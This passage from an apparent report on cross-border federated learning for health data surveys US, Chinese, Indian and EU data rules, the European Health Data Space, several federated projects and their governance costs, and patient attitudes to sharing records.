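In January 2025 the US Department of Justice issued a national security rule that limits certain countries' access to Americans' sensitive data (Federal Register, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, 2025). The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025 and was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guidance page from the Colorado medical campus CU Anschutz, lists the "countries of concern" as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

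The rule applies once the data cover enough people, counted over 12 months:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Other "'omic" data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | More than 10,000 US persons |
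| Personal financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Certain identifiers, such as account or device numbers linked together | More than 100,000 US persons |

A legal blog post, Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025), notes that some of these thresholds are much lower than the word "bulk" suggests. There is no threshold for government-related data, which include certain data about federal employees.

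The rule still applies to de-identified records. Its definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025), covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". A hospital can therefore meet HIPAA's de-identification standard and still break this rule by giving access to a company whose access it restricts.

Who gets access to the data matters more than where the data are. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the rule covers people in or associated with countries of concern, including vendors and contractors. These "covered persons" include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and foreigners who live there or work for such a company. A Chinese citizen living in Boston is not normally a covered person, because the rule counts anyone in the United States as a US person.

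A project can therefore break the rule without moving any records. Suppose three US hospitals each hold the genomes of 300 patients and train a model together, with the server in Ohio. They hire a software company in Shanghai to maintain the training program, and its engineers can log in to the hospitals' computers. Each hospital exceeds the 100-genome threshold, so the arrangement is prohibited. If each hospital held only ordinary health records on 20,000 patients, they could hire the company, provided they followed federal security requirements designed to keep it from seeing usable data.

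It is harder to say when a model update or a finished model gives someone access to the data behind it. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot trained on Americans' health data that can repeat those data when prompted. The rule prohibits selling a covered person access to the chatbot if the seller knows, or should know, that the customer could extract the data this way. By the same reasoning, a model that cannot reveal its training records should be much safer to license. Secure aggregation and differential privacy can therefore still help, even though anonymising the original records does not.

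When the Justice Department issued the rule, it explained that the rule generally does not restrict research collaborations that involve no payment or other consideration. Work under a federal grant is also exempt. A company that pays hospitals to join a federation and then licenses the model abroad is therefore much more likely to be restricted than a group of universities sharing a model for free.

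Since April 2025, the NIH has separately barred institutions in the countries of concern from its controlled-access databases, which hold genetic and other sensitive data. The ban applies regardless of the number of patients or whether anyone is paid. The NIH has also told researchers not to share generative AI models trained on its controlled-access genomic data, because the models might leak the data. A US hospital that trained such a model and sent the parameters to its partners each round could breach this restriction even if all the partners were in the United States.

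*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) describes how federation software can expose patients' data. The framework uses NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used program in which one participant, the "lead", can submit the model that every site trains. A careless or malicious lead could submit a large language model that memorises patients' data, then recover the data by prompting it. McWeeney recommends formally reviewing everyone with an important role in a project that uses high-risk data and giving each person only the access they need. A federation that includes Americans' genomes therefore has to check where its partners' staff live and who employs them, as well as where its servers are.

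### China's rules on personal information and genetic resources

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats health data as sensitive and regulates its export. A hospital that wants to send such data abroad normally has to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, sign a standard contract with the recipient and file it with the regulator, or obtain certification. Under rules from March 2024, the security assessment is compulsory if the hospital has sent sensitive information on 10,000 or more people abroad since 1 January of the current year. It is also compulsory for "important data", which covers data whose misuse could endanger national security or public health.

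Records kept on a Chinese server can still fall under these requirements, because the regulator's guidance treats data as exported if someone abroad can search or download them. An engineer abroad with a login to a Guangzhou hospital's training computer could therefore trigger the rules, much as an engineer in Shanghai could trigger the US rule.

The law does not apply to anonymised information, which it defines as information that cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored to a form that can. Updates that blend data from thousands of patients might qualify, but not if an attacker could recover a patient's record from them. As under the GDPR, hospitals that use federation still need an export route unless they can show that their updates are anonymous.

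Genetic data are subject to a second set of rules, China's regulations on human genetic resources, which the National Health Commission now administers. Foreign organisations may not collect or store these resources in China, or send them abroad. They can use them only by working with a Chinese institution, usually with government approval. Before a Chinese institution gives genetic information to a foreign partner or opens it to the partner's use, it must notify the government and submit a backup copy. The government also conducts a security review if the information includes genome or exome sequences from more than 500 people. (An exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins.)

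These rules apply to letting a foreign partner use data as well as to sending data abroad. If a laboratory in Lisbon sends a model to train on genomes in Guangzhou, the genomes stay in China, but the laboratory is arguably using them. It would be unwise to start without asking whether the project needs approval. The rules exclude clinical data and medical images, so a federation that trains on chest scans has to deal only with the personal information law and is much more likely to avoid a lengthy government review.

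### India's new data protection rules

India is replacing its data protection law. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government published the detailed rules in November 2025. Most duties are due to take effect in May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 let companies send medical records abroad if the recipient protects them equally well and either the patient has consented or a contract with the patient requires the transfer.

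India's new Act permits transfers to any country unless the government restricts them. In this respect it is more permissive than the GDPR, which requires a legal ground for each transfer. However, the government can set conditions on making data available to foreign states, and it can require the largest or riskiest data users to keep specified kinds of data in India.

Federation is therefore less useful for dealing with transfer restrictions in India than in China or the EU. An Indian hospital's main difficulty may be getting permission to train on the records at all. Zhang and colleagues describe the Act as centred on consent. It exempts research that follows government standards and does not lead to decisions about particular people, but a study that pooled the records could qualify too. Federation would become more useful if India later restricted transfers to certain countries or required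 some health data to stay in the country.

### How the European Health Data Space will work

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation that sets common rules for access to health records. It covers their use in patients' own care and their secondary use, such as in research, policy and product development. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, most rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some kinds of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, apply from 2031.

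A researcher who wants records from several countries will go through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to a health data access body, an authority that each country must set up. One application can cover several countries.
2. Each country's body checks whether the purpose is allowed, the data are necessary, and the researcher has a legal basis and adequate safeguards. It has three months to decide, and can take three more for a complex case. It may recognise another country's decision but does not have to.
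3. If the body grants a data permit, it requests the records from the hospitals. It must make them available to the researcher within two months of receiving them, unless it sets a longer period.
4. The researcher analyses the data in a secure processing environment. Nobody can download personal data from it, and the access body checks what researchers ask to take out.

The researcher gets anonymised records if those are enough for the study, and otherwise pseudonymised ones. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once. Removing personal data from the environment or trying to identify patients can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

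These deadlines could save researchers a lot of time. *Reality Check* (Fröhlich, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) says that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements for a European project can easily take one to two years. But the EHDS does not abolish national ethics reviews, and the access bodies will need enough staff to meet the deadlines.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already granted, so records could remain in use for years. Countries can also let public bodies use opted-out patients' records for certain important purposes, if there is no other timely way to get the data.

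Hospitals have less choice than patients under the EHDS. A hospital that holds the requested records must supply them. If it deliberately obstructs their use, the access body can fine it for each day of delay. This contradicts part of the usual argument for federation, that hospitals can decide which projects to join.

Access from outside the EU is more restricted. The bodies must store and process personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. Researchers outside the EU can apply only if their country joins the EHDS network or gives EU researchers similarly open access to its data. The rule that lets countries join does not apply until 2035. EU countries can add further limits on transfers of personal health data.

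Even anonymous data may face restrictions if they leave the EU. Under the EHDS, non-personal health data are "highly sensitive" if sending them abroad creates a risk that patients could be re-identified by means beyond those now reasonably likely to be used, for example because the data describe only a few scattered patients. The Commission can set protective conditions for such transfers. A model trained on patients with a rare disease could therefore be anonymous under the GDPR and still need extra protection under the EHDS before a partner in Canada could receive it.

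### Whether the EHDS favours federation

The regulation's introduction supports "bringing questions to data instead of moving those data" whenever possible. Its cross-border network, HealthData@EU, will connect national systems instead of copying all their data into one European database. A country can designate a hospital as a "trusted health data holder", which can run its own secure environment and advise on applications to use its records. In principle, such hospitals could train a shared model without giving their records to a national authority.

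*Piloting an infrastructure for the secondary use of health data* (Christiansen, Doupi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of HealthData@EU with 17 partners, including organisations that might become access bodies. One of the pilot's studies, *Feasibility of mapping cross-country population coronavirus disease 2019 metrics*, used a federated design to compare COVID-19 across countries. Jacquemin observes that EU policy on health data increasingly promotes federated learning.

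The detailed rules also suggest that data will be analysed in central environments. By default, hospitals upload records to an environment that a national access body provides, and researchers work there. If two or more countries ask, the Commission can provide one environment for data from all of them, which would pool the data, though under strict controls. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* warns that the EHDS could reinforce the central "data silos" it is supposed to break up.

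Secure environments can also make federated learning impossible. In Finland, researchers must analyse health data for secondary use in secure environments that do not let model parameters enter or leave automatically. Fröhlich and colleagues report that this prevents Finland from joining decentralised analysis across borders, and argue that secure environments must change to allow it.

The checks suit a researcher who takes out a few tables at the end of a study. A federation across five countries that trains for 200 rounds would produce 1,000 updates, and training would be impractical if a person had to approve each one as a download. An access body could instead approve the model and software in advance, limit what can leave, and let the updates pass automatically. The body would need to be confident that the updates contain no personal data, or have a way to send them between secure environments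 without releasing them to the researcher.

The Commission must set the technical requirements for secure environments and for HealthData@EU by 26 March 2027. Those requirements will affect the outcome more than the introduction's general support for leaving data in place. If they allow automatic exchange, the most likely result is that records will be pooled within each country, often outside the hospital, and models will be trained across the national environments.

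### A test of compliance by design

Some researchers say that their projects comply with the law because of their federated design. In *Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks*, Liu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) discuss a network linking Portugal, Macau and the Chinese province of Guangdong. They write that, by exchanging only parameters, federated learning "ensures compliance with data protection regulations in all participating countries".

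Researchers used computers in Lisbon, Macau and Guangzhou to train a model that predicts daily COVID-19 cases from the previous seven days, with the coordinating server in Lisbon. Omicron had spread earlier in Portugal than in the two Chinese regions, and the researchers wanted to know whether Portugal's experience could help forecast the later outbreaks without anyone moving the data.

For forecasts one day ahead, the shared model's average error was 2.8% of each region's highest daily count, compared with 24% for models trained on one region and 3% for a model trained on pooled data. For forecasts seven days ahead, the error was 14.4% for the shared model, 25.4% for the single-region models and 12% for the pooled model. Portugal's data unsurprisingly helped, because the Guangdong model had been trained on almost no cases before the big outbreak it had to predict.

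Training of the federated forecasting model became unstable after 71 rounds, and the researchers chose the version from the round with the lowest error. They acknowledge that this choice may make the model look better than it is. They also did not compare it with simpler, conventional forecasting methods.

The legal claim is much weaker than the technical one. The data were public daily totals of reported cases, with no information about individual patients. Anyone could lawfully have copied and combined them, as the researchers did for the pooled comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the value of federation still needs to be confirmed on restricted data. The project showed that computers in the three places could exchange updates reliably, but it could not show that exchanging updates from patients' records would be legal.

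The size of the updates also shows why "only parameters" is a poor guide to legal risk. Each region's data was 411 daily counts, while the model had about 52,000 parameters, so every update contained more than 100 times as many numbers as the data it came from. This did no harm because the case counts were public, but with patients' records, regulators would need to know what those numbers could reveal.

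If the three sites had used hospital records, Guangzhou would have had to show that its updates to Lisbon were anonymous or use one of China's export routes. China treats Macau as outside the mainland for this purpose, so remote access from Macau to the Guangzhou records could also count as an export. Lisbon would have had to assess whether the combined model, trained partly on Portuguese patients' records, was anonymous before sending it to Macau and Guangzhou, neither of which has an EU adequacy decision. If the records had included genetic data, China's separate rules on its foreign use would also have applied.

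### Whether federations will stay regional

Peltonen and Chomutare, who ran the Nordic-Baltic network, expect successful federations to be regional. In *Federated learning’s uncomfortable truth*, they argue that their network benefited from existing trust, similar laws and a shared culture, and that a global federation is "blocked less by technology than by trust". They also cite the European Health Data and Evidence Network, which has converted more than 210 data sources in 30 countries to a common format for federated studies.

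The tumour project, which had sites on six continents, is a counter-example. So is the approval-checking platform that Zhang and colleagues installed in four countries across Europe, Asia and Africa, although they tested its accuracy only in a simulation. They found that all four countries required the project to verify which institutions were taking part, get approval for each study, and keep records of who did what. Hospital networks often block incoming connections, so the platform has each hospital's computer contact the server first.

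Under these laws, which hospitals can train a model together will probably depend more on political alliances than on geography. A US federation for cancer genomics could probably include hospitals in Toronto, Oxford and Delhi, with the right contracts and approvals. Adding a hospital in Guangzhou would require complying with China's rules on genetic resources and preventing the hospital's staff from accessing Americans' genomes. If the project used the NIH's controlled-access data, the Guangzhou hospital could not access that data at all.

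## Why hospitals hold back, and what federation changes for them

Hospitals often refuse to share records even when the law allows it. The managers and lawyers who approve a project rarely gain much from it, but they have to answer for whatever goes wrong. Advocates of federated learning predict that hospitals unwilling to pool their records will join a federation instead, because the records stay where they are, but whether a hospital joins depends on why it was unwilling to pool them.

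Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who have tried to build federations. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who knew such projects well, nine of them in healthcare, for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. They compared the problems these people raised with the topics of the 200 most-cited papers on federated learning between organisations. The papers focused on technical matters such as sending fewer updates and handling differences between sites' data. The interviewees talked more about whether organisations understood federated learning, whose lawyers had to approve it and why anyone would want to join. All of them already worked in the field, so the interviews provide little evidence about hospitals that never considered it.

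### Six reasons for refusing

**Fear of a breach and of liability.** With federation, a hospital no longer has to worry about thieves stealing a copy of its records from someone else's database, but it has to connect a training computer to the outside world. In *Challenges in Implementing the Local Node Infrastructure* (2023), Jacobs, Ehrengut and colleagues describe installing such a computer in Leipzig as part of RACOON, a network that links the radiology departments of all 38 German university hospitals. They warn that opening ports for data transfer gives an external party a way in and exposes weaknesses. Liability for the model's mistakes is no clearer than before. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, says it is ambiguous who is liable for diagnostic errors in federated learning. If one hospital's badly labelled scans caused an error, the others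 would struggle to prove it.

Federation settles some legal questions and raises others, such as whether an update is personal data. Each organisation's legal team has to approve the project, so one cautious lawyer can delay it for everyone. Kuo and colleagues also heard that people within the same organisation can disagree about federation. Some like it because it may overcome regulatory limits, while others object to this because they care about what the regulations are meant to protect.

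Federation helps most with loss of control, since a hospital can refuse to run a job or switch off the computer. The hospital has much less control over what the model has already learned, since removing that may mean retraining. Some of the researchers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed instead favour having each hospital train its own model to completion and the server merge the models once. This would make it much easier to remove one hospital's model later.

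Hospitals hold back partly because their data has commercial value. Federation lets a hospital keep its records exclusive, but the hospital also helps improve a model that its competitors will receive. Kuo and colleagues found that the organisations with the least data often stand to gain the most. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the one with 6,000 patients may already have a decent model, so it would mainly be helping the one with 1,000. Federations therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size, which contribute similar amounts and all get the model. This is fair to the members, but it can leave out the small or unusual hospitals whose patients' data the model most needs.

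Federation adds to the demands on hospital staff time, because each hospital has to run the training software as well as prepare its data. *Development and Design of FLKit* lists 11 professional roles that such projects commonly involve, from data steward to legal adviser. In Leipzig, the project supplied its software for one brand of virtual machine but the hospital used another, and converting it caused a delay. The hospital's server rack also had room for only one graphics processor. One developer told Kuo and colleagues that some hospital IT departments would not grant administrator access to the project at all, and the developer expected that researchers would have to visit in person.

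**Distrust of partners.** With federation, a hospital no longer needs to trust its partners with its records, but it does need to trust the code they send and the quality of the data they train on. Every deployed project in the interviews relied on legal contracts and a single trusted coordinator. A contract can't stop an attack, but it lets the victim seek redress. One interviewee in finance reported that outside partners wanted to deal only with the coordinator, not with each other. For organisations like that, federation works much like a pooled database with a trusted custodian, except that the custodian holds far less data.

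There is also direct evidence that federation can bring in organisations that cannot pool their data. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* (Dolk, Damase-Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes a European network that studies whether medicines taken in pregnancy cause birth defects. Nineteen registries send anonymised cases to a central database. Ten centres also take part in a "distributed database", where each analyses its own records and shares only the results. Five of those ten, including the registries for Finland, Norway and Sweden, do not contribute to the central database. The main obstacle for such partners is data protection law on linked records, so the network is better evidence that federation can get around legal barriers than that it can overcome reluctance. The network also produces statistics and does not train models.

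### What 19 experts said about European networks

Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2026), legal researchers in Ghent and Amsterdam, studied the legal side of these problems in *Anonymization, accountability, and access*. Between March 2024 and April 2025, they interviewed 19 experts who had helped design or run federated networks for health data. The experts came from law, ethics, medicine, data science, AI and project management, and their networks were used for simple queries as well as federated learning.

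The experts found federation useful for opening talks with hospitals. One described these talks as "a conversation about comfort", because people are reassured to hear that the data will stay on their own systems. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani conclude that federation can bring in new data holders, but the legal and technical work still has to follow.

The reassurance can cause trouble later if organisers overstate it. According to one expert, after a project promises that "data never leaves", engineers find they need to move some data temporarily, and researchers ask to see a few records to judge whether the dataset is worth applying for. A hospital might have agreed to either request at the start, but after an absolute promise both look like a breach. Organisers would do better to list from the beginning what will leave the hospital, who will see it and for how long.

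Ethics review posed a related problem, because researchers have to describe the data processing in their application, often before they have settled the technical design. One project's approval stated that AI developers would not access the data, which proved unworkable when the team built the network. Several experts also thought that committees understood federated projects poorly. Rules on ethics review differ between countries, so each hospital needed advice from lawyers in its own country, and administrative and legal bottlenecks kept some hospitals from joining.

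The experts had no standard contract to work from. Some projects used joint controller arrangements and others used data processing agreements. One expert thought a consortium agreement and a study protocol could sometimes be enough. Another recalled long negotiations among lawyers from different countries, even though the consortium was closed to outsiders. The lawyers had little difficulty with the hospitals' own computers, but they struggled to agree on who could use the central one and what its host would be responsible for. A pooled database raises much the same questions, so keeping the records apart had not avoided them.

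Engineers often found the lawyers' requirements too abstract to turn into software. The experts also disagreed about who counted as a controller under the GDPR and whether the data in their networks were anonymous. Some favoured a middle category of "functionally anonymous" data, where access controls and trained researchers make identification very unlikely, even though the same data might identify people elsewhere. A network can help by developing anonymisation tools for hospitals that lack the expertise to make their own.

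With federation, hospitals also provide computing services to outside researchers, and may have to check results before releasing them. This work is unfamiliar to hospitals, and those that joined to avoid handing over data may not have expected it.

Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani found many of the experts through EU-funded projects and personal contacts, relied on the experts' accounts, and did not measure costs or outcomes. Their findings are a good guide to what can go wrong in a European network, but they don't show how often it does.

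### Keeping control while giving some of it up

Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani identify a paradox in federated networks. Hospitals join to keep control of their data, but the network works well for researchers only if the hospitals give up some of it. The experts disagreed on how to resolve this. One argued that organisers cannot tell hospitals they control their data and then ask them to delegate decisions to a central committee. Another called asking every hospital for permission an "administrative nightmare".

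A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a researcher needs data from ten hospitals, and each independently approves 95% of requests. The chance that all ten will approve a particular request is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if they all agree, the full study can't begin until the slowest has replied. The experts discussed three main ways to handle requests:

| Model | What happens to a request | What each hospital keeps | Main weakness |
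|---|---|---|---|
| Site-by-site approval | Every hospital reviews it and has to say yes | The full decision | Delays and differing conditions multiply |
| Central access committee | One committee decides for all, within limits the hospitals have agreed | A say in the limits, and perhaps a seat | Some hospitals' policies require their own review |
| Veto | It goes ahead at each hospital unless that hospital refuses | The power to stop it | Silence may mean that nobody read the request |

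In the anal cancer study atomCAT2, each of the 16 centres obtained approval from its own ethics board or equivalent and sent a copy to the coordinator, according to *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*. The Health Research Authority also gave central approval for the British centres. A national body like this can reduce duplication within a country, but it has no power over hospitals in other countries.

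A central committee is usually the fastest option. It can include patients, members of the public and hospital representatives, and one expert asked whether hospitals with more data should have more say. The committee may now have to judge the algorithm as well as the researcher, so it would need members who understand how a model can leak records. Some experts wanted the committee only to advise, and one said that hospitals usually follow such advice anyway.

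One compromise is to let one hospital decide on behalf of the others. Another is for the network to sort requests into fast, medium and slow tracks. In one expert's version, requests similar to ones already approved go through quickly, while new kinds of work and studies of children or rare conditions get individual scrutiny. Combining these tracks with a veto seems most promising, because hospitals would no longer review every routine request but could still stop any request that worried them.

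Each site can keep control of its data even after pooling it. Registries in the EUROmediCAT network, for example, still own the data they send to its central database, and each must consent before a study can use its data. A steering group reviews proposals every three months, and the registries' consent then typically takes another month. However, a registry that has sent a copy relies on the database's custodian to respect its refusal, whereas a hospital in a federation can enforce its own refusal by not running the job.

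### What the Nordic-Baltic network built

The nine-member Nordic-Baltic network planned a system that would learn from doctors' notes in Norwegian, Swedish, Danish, Finnish and Estonian, according to *FederatedHealth*, the project page of the network's funder, Nordic Innovation. The system would find mentions of medical implants, which can make an MRI scan dangerous, and detect harmful reactions to drugs. The final product would be a "virtual data warehouse" for researchers.

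Chomutare, Babic and colleagues (2024) report the first technical results in *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network*. They connected six sites, two of them at hospitals, using NVIDIA FLARE. To avoid risking patients' data on an untested network, they used a public collection of texts to train a model to find medical terms. They measured the model by F1, which combines the share of flagged terms that are correct with the share of real terms that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1.

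A central simulation of two sites scored 0.97, and the real network scored 0.97 with two sites and 0.96 with four or six. When one of two sites held 90% of the data, the score stayed at 0.97. The connections between institutions therefore did little harm to training. But the simulation was itself a federation, so these figures do not compare federated with pooled training. The researchers had not yet dealt with differences in format between the members' own health records, which might have been harder to overcome.

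In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, their later account of the project, Peltonen and Chomutare report that firewall settings alone took weeks. Members spent months writing a common model for working together and a code of conduct, which the institutions needed even though the software did not. The code covers security, bias, openness about a model's limits and responsibility for the accuracy of each member's data. Members also held workshops to agree on vocabulary, because even "data quality" meant different things to doctors, lawyers and computer scientists.

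Members had predicted many of these difficulties. Before the technical work began, they ranked the likely obstacles for *Barriers and Facilitators for Federated Health Data Networks*, with security and privacy concerns and technical infrastructure at the top.

Staffing was a constant problem. Every site needed someone who thoroughly understood the code running on its computer, and Chomutare and colleagues admit that this expertise was not always available. They also call the consortium's funding "not nearly enough". Peltonen and Chomutare advise spending most of a project's budget on coordination, governance and helping the professions understand each other, and they count the collaboration itself as the main achievement. That seems fair, but their account gives no results for implants or drug reactions, so it is unclear how well the network would have worked for its intended purpose.

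Peltonen and Chomutare argue that pooling records in a central database would in many cases worsen the same gaps in governance, difficulty of coordination and lack of trust. This is persuasive for governance and trust, because the institutions in five countries would still have had to agree on terms, and would also have had to choose one of themselves, or an outsider, to hold everyone's records. It is less persuasive for coordination, because they also say that work one engineer could do in a centralised system took several coordinated teams in theirs. They did not build a pooled version to compare.

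The project has now closed, which raises the question of who runs a network after its grant ends. In *A roadmap for federated learning projects using health data*, Kommusaar, Elunurm and colleagues draw on the same collaboration to describe six phases of a project, from planning to publication. They recommend testing the platform on artificial or non-sensitive data first and deciding in advance what would justify stopping. They also think a permanent coordinating body or host organisation is necessary. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani found that many projects have no clear candidate for that role, and that organisations are often reluctant to take it on.

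### The Oregon framework for reviewing projects

A hospital that is willing to federate still has to decide which projects are safe. McWeeney and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University developed a framework for this from their work on the US National Cancer Institute's prototype federated network. An AI governance committee and the hospital's chief information security officer first rate the data and the model separately. Genetic data and identifiable health information count as high risk, while artificial or aggregated data count as low risk. A model is high risk if it is complex enough to memorise records, as a large language model is, or if it directly affects patients' care. The two ratings determine the review:

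| Data risk | Model risk | What the AI committee examines | What the security review requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorisation and resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, access limited by role, and homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation and resistance to attack | Vetted administrators and access limited by role |
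| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness and resistance to attack | Access limited by role, with extra scrutiny of leads and site administrators |
| Low | Low | A quick review | Access limited by role |

The framework uses the roles in NVIDIA FLARE. A project administrator sets up the network, an organisation administrator protects each site's systems and data, and a lead supplies the model and training code. There are also ordinary members. For high-risk data, the hospital must vet both kinds of administrator and should also vet the lead.

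Suppose several academic hospitals want to train a large language model to advise doctors, using health records that include genetic results. McWeeney and colleagues use this as their example of a project in which both the data and the model are high risk. The review would go roughly as follows:

1. **Suitability.** The committee reads the model card, a standard document that describes what a model is for and how it performs, along with earlier publications. It checks that the developers have already tested the model on public or simulated data for the same purpose.
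2. **Tests before training.** The developers supply notebooks of code and results. These should show whether the model performs consistently across the hospitals, treats groups of patients fairly, memorises rare cases or gives way to simulated attacks.
3. **People and permissions.** The security team reviews a document on the qualifications of everyone in an important role. It also checks the software's authorisation file, which sets what each role may do.
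4. **Protection of updates.** The team checks the privacy file and the settings for the server and each site. The developers have to justify their choice of epsilon, ideally with a smaller trial on similar public data. They should use the lowest value at which the model still works. If no acceptably low value works, they should reconsider the model, the need for sensitive data or the use of federated learning.
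5. **Tests after training.** The committee repeats its assessment on the finished model before any doctor uses it, and the hospitals monitor it afterwards.

The third step can lead to a dispute over code. The lead will want to correct the training program quickly when something goes wrong, but a site administrator may see new code from outside as a threat. If hospitals block it, the lead has to ask staff at each one to install every change. If a hospital allows it, the hospital runs a program that it may not have checked, and an intruder there could copy or alter the lead's code.

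The protections in the fourth step also add overhead. In NVIDIA's tests, homomorphic encryption, which hides the updates from the server, made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger, so a 150-megabyte update would grow to about 2.25 gigabytes. The hospitals might still need differential privacy to protect the finished model. McWeeney and colleagues recommend keeping both for high-risk data.

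Most projects would face less scrutiny. If the same hospitals trained a simple decision-tree model on de-identified clinical records for research only, they would need just the quick review under the framework. Adding genetic data could make the data high risk and bring back much of the scrutiny.

The framework's main strength is directing effort to the projects that need it. But McWeeney and colleagues present it as an illustration and have not tested whether it catches dangerous projects or saves time. Two of them work for NVIDIA, whose software they use as the example. If ten hospitals each applied the framework separately, a project would go through ten reviews. McWeeney and colleagues suggest that the hospital with the most mature process could lead one review for everyone, which would again require the others to delegate some control.

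### Time and money compared with pooling

No published study appears to have directly compared the time and money hospitals need to train the same medical model by pooling their data and by federation. The closest are two studies of statistical analysis, and in both, federation was slower or more expensive.

The EUROmediCAT network runs both kinds of database, and Dolk and colleagues compare what a study needs in each:

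| | Central database | Distributed database |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | One | One at each centre |
| Time to get permission | Typically four months | Depends on the study's complexity |
| Programmers | One | One at each centre, though they can share templates |
| Cost of data | €30,000 | About €30,000 per centre |

At those prices, the data for an eight-centre study would cost about €240,000 in the distributed database. But much of the extra cost pays for linking the registries to prescription records, which the central database does not require. Linking also gives researchers much better information. In Wales, 17% of birth-defect cases had a recorded medicine in early pregnancy in the registry's own data, compared with 45% after linking. Because the linked records can't cross national borders, researchers could not have pooled them at the lower price.

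*A comparison of synthetic data generation and federated analysis* measured the time more directly. Researchers in Montreal and Vienna studied heart health using national surveys of about 79,000 people. In one version, they linked servers in the two cities and ran a federated analysis. In the other, the Canadian team made an artificial dataset that imitated its survey, and the Austrian team combined it with the real Austrian data. Both versions led to the same main conclusions.

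The federated version took 18 months to set up and the pooled one took a month. Setting up the servers took only 10 hours in Canada and 8 in Austria, and learning and writing the new code took another three weeks. Planning, security checks and approvals took nearly all the rest. The comparison exaggerates the usual gap, because the team was building its first federated system, and doing so during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pooled version also avoided the hardest step, sending real Canadian records abroad, by using artificial data instead, so it tested artificial data as well as pooling.

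Estimates for federated learning are rougher. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* says that ethics review and data use agreements often take 6 to 12 months, but does not compare this with pooled projects, which need many of the same approvals. In Leipzig, Jacobs and colleagues report that differences in data protection law between jurisdictions significantly slowed agreement on data sharing, even though RACOON operates in a single country.

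These costs look more reasonable if hospitals reuse the network. Once members have agreed on contracts and standards, a new project or hospital can adopt them instead of starting over. RACOON was designed for many studies, and its hospitals can choose between federated work and pooling data for each one. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* explains that the network has a computer at every hospital for federated work and a secure central cloud for pooled datasets.

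RACOON also provides some evidence that federation can be worth the effort. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained a model at six of the hospitals to outline signs of lung disease on scans. They compared it with simpler options, including letting each hospital train its own model and averaging the predictions, which takes much less coordination. The federated approach performed better in every scenario they tested. They still had to persuade busy people to take part, and they recommend giving scientific credit to the IT staff and radiologists who do the work, as well as to their institutions.

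Small hospitals may not be able to afford the staff and equipment that federation requires. Peltonen and Chomutare warn that federation could increase inequality for this reason, and propose different levels of membership. Full partners would contribute to every part of a project, while others would supply data or particular skills and get help with the rest. A rural hospital could then join without employing its own machine-learning engineer. But if a university helped by running the training computer on its own premises, the hospital would have to send its records there.

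## What patients object to, and whether federation answers it

Patients who object to the use of their records usually object to who will use them, what they will be used for, and not being asked. Advocates of federated learning predict that people who dislike sharing their records will accept federation because the records stay with their own hospital. Hardly any researchers have tested this prediction on patients, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys about sharing in general, experiments on other privacy guarantees, and disputes in which large numbers of people withdrew their records from national programmes.

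### Why surveys are a weak guide to what people do

Trust is a person's belief that an organisation will handle their data properly when they cannot check. Willingness to share is what they say they would allow. Acceptance is going along with an existing arrangement, either by agreeing to it or by not opting out. None of these guarantees the others. A patient may distrust a hospital's computer security and still share her scans because she wants a treatment for her disease, and millions of people accept databases they have never heard of.

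*The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* (Wilke, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,004 people in Germany in December 2023. Parliament was then voting to give everyone with statutory health insurance an electronic record, and to open those records to researchers, unless they objected. When asked whether they would share data from such a record anonymously for medical research, 43.4% said yes, 22.6% said no and the rest were undecided. But 8.9% said they already had one of these records, while official figures put the share at about 1%, so some respondents had evidently confused the records with something else when they gave their opinions.

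Earlier German surveys had found about eight in ten people willing to have their data used. Wilke suspects those surveys were too optimistic, partly because they recruited online and so missed people wary of technology. One question also made it hard to say no, by asking people to agree to anonymous use "so that" doctors could recognise diseases better and develop new treatments.

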